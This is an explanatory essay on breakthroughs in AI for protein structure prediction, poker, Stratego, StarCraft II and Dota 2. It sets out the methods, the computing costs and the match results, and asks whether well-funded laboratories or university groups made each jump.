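He gave three reasons why DeepMind had done it: the people on the team, resources and organisation. He thought a different group within DeepMind would probably have had a different result, and he put more weight on organisation than on resources. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties, and eighteen of them shared first authorship of the contest abstract. At a university, students and junior researchers come and go, and each needs individual credit to build a career.

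AlQuraishi also saw a drawback to moving so fast. If the work had taken ten years, several laboratories would have published their own approaches, and some of those ideas might have been useful for other problems. He still preferred having AlphaFold 2. He thought the same fast, focused approach could solve other well-defined problems but was a poor way to find new ones.

### The contests since 2020

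DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022 or CASP16 in 2024, but its software dominated both. In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries took part, and most of them used some version of AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that the best groups usually did slightly better than AlphaFold alone by collecting better alignments, generating many more candidate structures, or adding older methods based on physics.

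After 2020, accuracy on single chains rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because the remaining differences between predicted and measured structures are mostly measurement errors. Very large proteins are the main exception. Of the 21 targets on which nobody scored 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Instead of using AlphaFold 2's structure module, it starts from random atom positions and gradually refines them. On single protein chains in the 2024 contest, it had the same median score as a public server running AlphaFold 2 but failed badly less often. The highest-scoring entrant was another automatic server, run by an academic group.

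Predicting the structure of a single protein chain is now routine. AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues, not counting the time to search the databases. In 2022 DeepMind published predictions for nearly every catalogued protein. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger open collection from the program ESMFold2. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general-purpose coding agents can also make reasonable predictions if they have access to the databases.

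#### Protein complexes

Most proteins work by joining with others to form complexes. In 2020 AlQuraishi predicted that moving from single chains to complexes would be easier than solving single chains had been. The results of the next contest, in 2022, largely supported him. Entrants adapted AlphaFold to predict complexes, and accuracy rose sharply after little progress in 2020.

A university program called DMFold won that year. *One step forward towards deep‐learning protein complex structure prediction* reports that it scored 35.4 in the assessors' ranking, compared with 29.9 for the runner-up and 12.3 for the standard version of AlphaFold for complexes. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports that the standard version finished 31st. DeepMind's work made the advance possible, but dozens of other groups got better results from it than the standard settings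 produced.

Progress then slowed. The typical best score in 2024 was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a prediction identifies the contacts between protein chains. This was a little higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think there is still room for improvement.

Antibodies are especially hard because an antibody and its target have not evolved together, so no paired mutations show where they touch. The best group in 2024 combined a traditional docking program, which searches for surfaces that fit together, with large numbers of AlphaFold predictions. Even so, scores were poor on three of the eight antibody targets.

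#### RNA and drug molecules

RNA structure prediction has seen hardly any of the progress that protein structure prediction has. In 2024, almost every RNA prediction made without a similar known structure to start from was inaccurate, and neural networks did no better than older methods. The predictions usually captured the standard pairs between RNA's building blocks but missed the unusual pairs that help give a molecule its overall shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of examples. Laboratories released only 116 new RNA-only structures in 2024, while the collection DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2 held about 170,000 structures, mostly of proteins.

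Results were mixed for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, the task that matters most for drug design. In 2024 the organisers set a test using data from drug companies and ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison. AlphaFold 3 beat every entrant, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. A chemist choosing which compound to make next would probably want an error below 1 ångström, so about half the predictions were good enough. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and many of the molecules resembled ones with known structures.

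Predicting how strongly a molecule binds went much worse. The best match between predicted and measured rankings scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If there are no ties, that means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the measured structures didn't help, so accurate shapes alone won't solve this problem.

#### Rome, 2026

The organisers presented the results of CASP17 in Rome in November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and antibodies, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a news report based on the Tianjin centre's announcement. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra related sequences, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their structures.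 Much the same approach worked in 2022 and 2024. The announcement gives rankings without scores, so it is unclear how much predictions in the hard categories have improved.

New data may help more than new networks in some of these areas. A British project called OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules within five years. RNA structures remain expensive to measure, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that the number measured will grow nearly as fast.

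## Poker, where university groups made the jump

Universities made the decisive advances in two-player poker, whereas DeepMind got well ahead of everyone else in Go and protein structure prediction. A group at the University of Alberta solved the simpler form of two-player poker in 2015. About two years later, programs from Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University beat professionals at the harder form within weeks of each other. A large company first took part in 2019.

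Both forms are versions of Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips.

### What hidden cards change

A Go program can estimate the value of a position and choose the move that leads to the best one, but when cards are hidden, a position has no fixed value. A cut-down version of Kuhn poker shows why. Kuhn poker is a three-card game that *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses as an illustration.

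Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann receives a king or a jack with equal chance, and Bob always has a queen. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold or add a chip to see her card. Ann always bets with a king, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a jack.

A bluff wins one chip if Bob folds and loses two if he calls. Whether Bob should call depends on how often Ann bluffs and on how she plays her kings. Ann therefore can't work out what a bluff is worth by searching ahead from the position where she holds a jack, because its value depends on what she would have done with a king.

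The usual goal in such games is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, Ann bluffs with one jack in three and Bob calls two bets in three. Ann wins an average of a third of a chip per hand, and Bob can't reduce that.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much less it earns per hand than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its worst possible opponent. Ann only breaks even if she never bluffs, because Bob can fold to every bet, or if she always bluffs, because he can call every time. In both cases her exploitability is a third of a chip, the amount an equilibrium strategy would earn her per hand.

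Researchers measure both winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. If Ann's chip were a big blind, her exploitability would be 333 mbb per hand. A professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb per hand from weaker players, and someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand.

A program can have low exploitability without winning much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A program can also do well in matches while having large weaknesses that no opponent has found.

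### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs find their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which researchers at Alberta introduced in 2007. It is a form of self-play. At each decision, the program keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, which records how much better the program would have done by always taking that action. The method repeats four steps:

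1. Work out what each action would earn on average if both players kept to their current strategies.
2. Subtract the average earnings of the current strategy, and add the difference to the action's regret.
3. Choose actions in proportion to their regrets, ignoring any that are negative.
4. Play the next round with the new strategies.

Suppose Ann starts by bluffing with half her jacks and Bob starts by calling half her bets. A bluff loses half a chip on average, checking loses one, and Ann's mixture of the two loses 0.75. Her regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking, so in the second round she bluffs with every jack. Bob now calls every time, because a third of Ann's bets in the first round were bluffs, which made calling better than folding.

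Now a bluff loses two chips, while checking would have lost one. Ann bluffed every time, so her regret for bluffing stays at 0.25, and her regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.75. In the third round she bluffs with a quarter of her jacks. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over many rounds approach the equilibrium, which is to bluff one time in three and call two times in three.

A full game has far more decisions, and play reaches some of them only rarely. CFR therefore weights the regret at each decision by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player tried to reach it. The "counterfactual" in the method's name refers to this hypothetical attempt. CFR's memory use grows in proportion to the number of decisions, whereas that of the best earlier methods grew with the square of that number.

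### Solving limit hold'em

In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, two leading researchers in the field, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. An annual computer poker contest began in 2006, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up limit hold'em. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008.

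The largest game that researchers could solve also went from about 4 million decision points in 2005 to 38 billion in 2012, growing about 3.7-fold a year. Limit hold'em has 13.8 trillion decision points once equivalent situations are merged.

Bowling's group solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em with a variant called CFR+, which resets an action's running total of regret to zero whenever it turns negative. In ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly for a long time builds up a large negative total, which later gains must cancel before the program tries the action again. In CFR+, the program tries it again as soon as it does well. The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years.

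The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because even a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not show with 95% confidence that Cepheus falls short of an exact solution.

The size of the jump depends on the measure. At the earlier rate of growth, going from 38 billion decision points to 13.8 trillion would have taken four and a half years. Alberta did it in between two and three, about two years ahead of the trend. The exploitability of the group's best programs had fallen from 298 mbb in 2007 to 37 in 2012, halving about every 20 months. At that rate, getting from 37 to 0.986 would have taken almost nine years, so Alberta was about six years ahead. The gain in actual play was small, since Alberta's 2011 program lost only 8 mbb per hand to Cepheus.

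### Beating professionals at no-limit

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can run CFR on the whole game. Until 2016, programmers usually solved a simplified version with about 10¹⁴, which they made by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, the program rounded it to a size in the simplified version, such as $100.

This left serious weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that an opponent designed to exploit leading contest programs could win more than 3,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand from them. The programs would have lost only a quarter as much by folding every hand.

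The table lists the main matches against professionals. Positive results are wins for the program.

| Date | Program | Opponents | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Claudico | Team of professionals | 80,000 | −91 | Borderline result |
| November–December 2016 | DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | ±40 |
| January 2017 | Libratus | Four two-player specialists | 120,000 | +147 | About ±80 |
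| 2019 | Pluribus | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | +48 | About ±50 |

Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. Moravčík and colleagues warn that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players of clearly different skill, so Claudico's loss could partly reflect bad luck. For their own match, they used a method that estimates how much each player gained from lucky cards and subtracts it. This cut the margin of error from 220 mbb to 40 mbb. Without the method, they would have needed about 30 times as many hands to reach the same precision.

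#### DeepStack

DeepStack came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. It runs CFR afresh at each decision instead of preparing a complete strategy in advance. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what would happen in the rest of the hand.

To keep each new solution consistent with earlier play, the program must store two lists: the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played, and the amount its opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The network needs the hand probabilities for both players, because the value of a hand depends on what else each player might be holding. DeepStack could make a decision in under five seconds on a single gaming graphics processor.

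DeepStack's huge margin is weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play, and only the top three could win a prize. DeepStack won 394 mbb per hand against those who finished, but it had no statistically clear lead over the best of them. Brown and Sandholm also point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that its opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best existing programs.

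#### From Claudico to Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon, where Sandholm's group had also built Claudico. Libratus won the more convincing match, beating each of its four opponents over 20 days. All four were specialists in this form of poker, and they shared $200,000, part of which depended on how well they did.

Libratus differed most from earlier programs in how it handled the later part of a hand. Like them, it started with a "blueprint", a solution to a simplified version of the game. From the third betting round onwards, it worked out a new, more detailed strategy during play. It did this again whenever an opponent bet an amount missing from the simplified version, so it no longer had to round the bet.

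Some earlier programs, including Claudico in the last betting round, had also recalculated during play. They assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so a clever opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus mostly avoided this by adding an imaginary option to the part of the game it was solving. With any hand, the opponent could leave and collect what that hand would have earned under the blueprint. Solving the game with this option pushes the program towards a strategy at least as strong as the blueprint against every hand.

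Libratus also repaired weaknesses overnight. It found the unusual bet sizes the professionals had used most, picked three and calculated responses to them for the next day.

To test how much solving during play helped Libratus, Brown and Sandholm matched it against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 contest. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 mbb per hand (margin of error 15). With solving during play, it won by 63 (margin of error 28). Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24.

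Carnegie Mellon also used much more computing power for Libratus, estimating that its preparation took about 15 million core-hours, compared with two or three million for Claudico. The blueprint's weak result suggests that a larger calculation in advance would not have been enough, though solving parts of the game during play also took a lot of computing.

There are too few earlier no-limit matches to say how many years ahead of the trend Libratus was. But going from a loss of 91 mbb to a win of 147 in under two years was a large improvement, even allowing for luck and changes in the opposing team.

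#### Pluribus

Pluribus extended these methods to six-player poker. Brown was working at Facebook by then, and the project was a collaboration between Facebook and Carnegie Mellon. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so it was unclear whether the approach would work.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb per hand after an adjustment for luck. This is good evidence that it could beat them, though the result is much less certain than Libratus's victory. Its main advance was that it needed less computation, because a more efficient way of looking ahead during play let it use a much less detailed blueprint.

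### Did poker need a rich laboratory?

The computing bills were large for a university but small for a technology company.

| Program | Computing used to prepare it |
|---|---|
| Cepheus | 900 core-years |
| Claudico | About 230 to 340 core-years |
| DeepStack | 175 core-years, plus half a year on a graphics processor |
| Libratus | About 1,700 core-years |
| Pluribus | 1.4 core-years |

Preparing Pluribus would have cost about $150 on rented machines, and preparing Libratus around $180,000 at the same price per core-hour. Neither university had to pay these prices, because both had access to public supercomputers. Libratus computed its strategy and played on a machine called Bridges, according to *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), an announcement by PSC, the Pittsburgh centre that ran the machine.

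Two-player poker is a clear counterexample to the claim that sudden progress on an old problem requires a rich newcomer. Before 2017, no large AI laboratory had produced a serious competitor from a dedicated poker project. David Silver of DeepMind co-wrote a 2016 paper on self-play in poker, but the breakthroughs came from groups that had worked on the game for more than a decade. IBM gave Alberta a grant, and two of DeepStack's lead authors were on leave from IBM's Prague office, but this hardly amounted to a rich laboratory taking up the problem.

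Poker was not neglected in other ways, since it had plenty of researchers, an annual contest and enough computing power. The contest let groups compare methods regularly and build on one another's work. In 2014, Alberta researchers published a safe way to re-solve part of a poker game, and the Prague researchers improved on it before joining the DeepStack project. The DeepStack and Libratus teams then independently arrived at similar ways of using the idea. This suggests that someone would probably have made the breakthrough soon even if one of the two teams had failed.

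Some of the same researchers have since reached superhuman play in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports this result for a form of chess where players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack.

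### Stratego

Stratego allows a more direct comparison between a rich laboratory and a university team. In this board game, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece. Poker programs can keep a value for each of the 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list.

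Few people had worked on Stratego. Small computer championships took place between 2007 and 2010, and the best programs still played like amateurs. DeepMind then built DeepNash. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes the program. The paper's 34 authors include Neil Burch, who had worked on both Cepheus and DeepStack, and Vincent de Boer, a former Stratego world champion.

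DeepNash learned through self-play and did not search ahead. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. DeepMind reduced this problem by penalising the program for moving away from a reference strategy, which helped its play stabilise. The stable strategy became the next reference, and the process repeated.

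In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the main online site for Stratego, and took third place in its rankings, still behind the best humans. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. A rich laboratory had made a large gain in a game that few people were working on, but nobody had kept the records needed to estimate that gain in years.

A team of six from four American universities overtook them with a program called Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran of the game calls the best player ever. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses throughout the three-week match. At the 2025 world championship,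 Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Ataraxos also kept its self-play from cycling through the same strategies, but it adjusted the size of its learning steps to match the strength of the penalty. Both started large and shrank during training. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used this network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, played each option forward from them and favoured the moves that did best. This gave it a practical form of search, which DeepNash lacked.

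Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the second network, and cost a few thousand dollars in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing for their main training run cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepMind's.

Timing helped the university team, which started with newer chips and three more years of research, including DeepMind's published results. Marc Lanctot of DeepMind co-wrote one of the papers behind the team's training method. The researchers also wrote an unusually fast simulator. But Ataraxos needed only 163 million games of self-play, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, which neither faster chips nor a faster simulator can explain.

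## StarCraft II and Dota 2

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI each built a program to play a competitive video game. DeepMind chose StarCraft II, after hobbyists and students had spent six years holding contests on an earlier version of the game. OpenAI chose Dota 2, which few researchers had worked on. Both programs beat professionals, but only OpenAI's beat the world champions, and it did so under simplified rules.

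### What makes these games hard

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and strategies. Both players act at the same time, so a program that takes too long to choose its actions falls behind.

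Players can usually see only the areas near their own units. To find out whether the opponent is preparing an early attack, they have to send a scout, and what it finds may soon be out of date.

At each step, AlphaStar decided what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at about 10²⁶ in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A Go player has only a few hundred moves to choose from at each turn. A StarCraft II game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of these actions.

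Actions also have delayed consequences. A player who builds the wrong units in the second minute may not find out until the armies meet in the eighth. If the only reward is for winning, the training algorithm has to determine which of several thousand actions contributed to the result.

There is also no single best way to play. *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (Churchill, 2016) describes a 2011 contest between StarCraft programs in which Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur, and Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet. As in Stratego, a program that trains only against itself can cycle through such strategies without improving.

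### The StarCraft contests

StarCraft programs, or bots, became practical in 2009, when an unofficial add-on let them read and control the original game. Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first contest in 2010, running it on two laptops and starting every game by hand. A team from Berkeley won with Overmind, which wore opponents down with fast flying units. One of its members was Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led AlphaStar. The bots also played a veteran of a 2001 StarCraft tournament, who had little trouble with most of them, though The Escapist reported that the best ones challenged him.

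Progress then slowed. From 2011 to 2013, the same three bots took the top three places in the longest-running contest, and the number of entrants fell to eight (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*). One came from a British software engineer, one from a French graduate student and one from the University of Alberta. New bots displaced them from 2014, and the contest had 28 entrants by 2017. A separate tournament that began as a university course had 78. Organisers kept some old bots in each year's contest, and those bots did worse over time, so the field was improving.

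StarCraft bots were still far below professional level. In 2017 Song Byung-gu, a leading South Korean player, beat four bots in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One bot made 19,000 actions a minute, while top players make up to 600. At the same event, a middling amateur lost all three of his games against bots. Čertický and colleagues thought the bots' main weakness was that they rarely changed plan during a game. In another match, a player used a single cheap unit to lure a bot's army around the map while he prepared his attack.

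Facebook entered the contests with a bot called CherryPi, which came sixth in the main 2017 contest, won the open division of the student tournament that winter and came second in the main contest in 2018. A Samsung team won that year with a bot that used hand-written strategies (MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*). *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) reports that another 2018 entrant used reinforcement learning to choose its overall plans and finished 11th of 25. A large company's interest was evidently not enough to produce a sudden improvement, though Facebook may have put far less into its bot than DeepMind put into AlphaStar.

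### From the easiest opponent to professionals

Vinyals (2016) announced DeepMind's project in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*. Blizzard, the game's maker, supplied an official interface for programs and a large collection of recorded games (replays). People working on the original game had to rely on the unofficial add-on, so DeepMind's entry brought better access to the problem as well as money.

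The first results in *StarCraft II* were poor. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tested standard reinforcement learning programs that acted about 180 times a minute, the pace of an intermediate player. The programs played small practice tasks about as well as a novice, but in the full game they could not beat the easiest of its ten built-in opponents.

In September 2018, Tencent researchers reported two programs that could beat all ten of StarCraft II's built-in opponents, including the three that cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map. One program used reinforcement learning and the other used rules, but both chose from actions that people had designed. *TStarBots* (2018) cites informal estimates that the strongest built-in opponent plays better than 50% to 70% of ranked human players.

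Three months later, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), DeepMind had trained it for 14 days, using 16 of Google's chips for each competing version. Each version played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

### The dispute over speed and the camera

Critics said those matches were unfair because AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision. A human player sees only one part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. AlphaStar had no such limit, so it could manage several fights at once. It also played only one race, on one map, and Wünsch wasn't using the race he plays professionally. Komincz won a later game against a prototype that did have to move the camera, but one game is weak evidence that the camera made the difference.

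DeepMind changed the rules for the next version, with advice from professionals and Blizzard. AlphaStar now had to move a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw and decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players.

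These limits addressed most of the complaint. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map and aim more precisely than a person at places outside the camera's view. Some players who watched its games thought certain actions were nearly impossible for a human. Wünsch judged the new conditions very fair and AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman, though by then he was working with DeepMind and co-authored its paper.

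DeepMind's tests also suggest that AlphaStar didn't depend on acting quickly. Both tightening and loosening the limit on actions made it weaker. DeepMind's explanation is that a faster program may spend its training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. Using the camera did weaken AlphaStar somewhat. A version that only imitated humans beat the hardest non-cheating built-in opponent in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it.

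In summer 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's official server, against players who had agreed they might face it. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents.

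### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human players. The network learned to predict a player's next action from what the player could see, using 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The network also received a summary of what each player had built, including their first 20 buildings and units, so it learned to play many different openings depending on the summary it was given. This version ranked above 84% of players on Battle.net before any reinforcement learning.

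Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward for winning. On its own, that reward does little to encourage new strategies. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. DeepMind therefore added rewards for following openings from human games and a penalty for straying too far from human play.

The program's opponents came from what DeepMind called a league. It held 12 programs in training at any time and saved copies of them as they changed, almost 900 in all. There were three kinds:

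- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the programs DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against themselves and against saved copies of everyone.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. They didn't have to be good at anything else.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that would beat every program in the league.

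When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation stage. The exploiter could then learn to exploit a different weakness, while the main agents kept training against the saved copy.

The league also had to decide which saved copies to practise against. Choosing evenly would waste most games on opponents that a main agent already beat. AlphaStar instead used this rule:

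chance of playing an opponent = (1 − x)ᵖ ÷ the sum of the same expression over all opponents

Here x is the share of games the agent wins against that opponent, and p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent plays the harder one 25 times as often, and never plays an opponent it always beats.

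Each of the 12 programs trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's chips, for a total of about 17,000 chip-days. DeepMind also ran 16,000 games at once for each program, using about 50,000 ordinary processor cores across all 12. A finished program needed only one high-end consumer graphics processor to play.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each part of the training contributed. They used a smaller set-up, with one map and one race, and rated the results on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing has 0 points.

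| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human openings | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

On this scale, the easiest built-in opponent has 418 points. Without human data, DeepMind's 2019 methods were too weak to beat it, as the programs of 2017 had been. Longer training might have helped, but in this test human replays raised the rating far more than the league did. The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points. A point is worth less on DeepMind's version of the Elo scale than in chess, so an agent trained with the exploiters would win roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its games against one trained without them.

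The training opponents made a bigger difference to how reliable the program was. An agent trained by ordinary self-play was only 21 points weaker than one that also practised against its hardest past opponents. But its win rate against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent, because it kept forgetting how to beat strategies it had beaten before.

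### A jump, or three years of work?

The table shows how StarCraft II programs improved after DeepMind's announcement.

| Date | Program | Level |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | DeepMind's first test programs | Unable to beat the easiest built-in opponent |
| September 2018 | Tencent's TStarBots | Better than perhaps 50% to 70% of players |
| December 2018 | Early AlphaStar | Beat two professionals under looser limits |
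| Summer 2019 | AlphaStar after 27 days in the league | Above 99.5% of players |
| Summer 2019 | AlphaStar after 44 days in the league | Above 99.8% of players |

The change looked sudden to outsiders. Shortly before AlphaStar's first matches, David Churchill, who ran the main bot contest, said of reaching expert level, "We aren't even close." He was right about the bots in his contest, which played the original StarCraft. DeepMind had by then been working on StarCraft II for two years but had published nothing close to AlphaStar's strength. DeepMind's 2019 AlphaStar paper has 42 authors, including David Silver and Aja Huang from the AlphaGo team.

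We can't reliably turn this into years of progress, because the contests never produced a series of ratings that linked bots to professionals, and StarCraft II had no serious programs before 2017. Forecasts give a rough idea. WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* reported in 2017 that Churchill guessed a bot would need about five years to beat a human. If he meant a professional, AlphaStar did it more than three years early. But The Gateway reported in 2011 that he expected computers to need ten years or more to win at the highest level, and AlphaStar did not prove him wrong.

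AlphaStar never beat the world's best players. Its highest rating was 6,275, with Protoss, while Wünsch, who was not the best professional in the game, was rated about 6,335. By Blizzard's formula, AlphaStar would have won about 46% of games against a player with his rating. DeepMind's test also did not let opponents play it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. Churchill called it the strongest StarCraft program to date but thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. DeepMind considered the challenge complete and did not pursue it further.

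Nobody seems to have clearly surpassed AlphaStar since. Tencent researchers used a similar league for *TStarBot-X* (2020), which played only Zerg. They tested it against Grandmaster and Master players but could not get it an official rank without Blizzard's permission. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still describes AlphaStar as the game's main milestone. Some newer work has a different aim. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, uses language models to adjust a program's strategy during play. The lack of progress against champions may therefore be due more to low interest than to the game's difficulty.

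DeepMind got there through three years of expensive work. For everyone else it was a jump, because the field had no program near professional level and no published results indicating that one was coming.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program acted around 20,000 times per game. At each step it chose one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

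There was little earlier work to build on. *The Dota 2 Bot Competition* (2021) lists contests for many other games, but for this kind of team game it mentions only one research program, which played League of Legends, Dota's main competitor. OpenAI first succeeded in 2017, when its program beat top professionals at a one-against-one version of Dota.

Playing as a full team was harder, so OpenAI started with simplified rules and gradually relaxed them. In the early matches, each team had several invulnerable couriers, which carry items to the heroes, instead of one that opponents could kill. OpenAI also slowed the program's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, as The Register (2018) reports. Two restrictions remained to the end. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and neither side could use certain items that let a player control several units at once. There are about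 4.9 million ways to fill two teams without repeats from 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from all 117.

The program also had help that human players don't get. Hand-written rules determined which items it bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier. It received the state of the game as a list of numbers, covering everything visible to its team at once, and didn't have to move a camera. Its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was close to a typical human's.

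The table shows its record against strong teams, from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
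| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The loss on 5 August came after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. The two losses later that month, at Dota's world championship, were more informative. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human teams found situations that the program couldn't escape. Those games were also the first with a single courier, and the main training run had been going for less than two months. Over the next eight months, the program went from losing to professionals to winning all 12 of its listed games against them.

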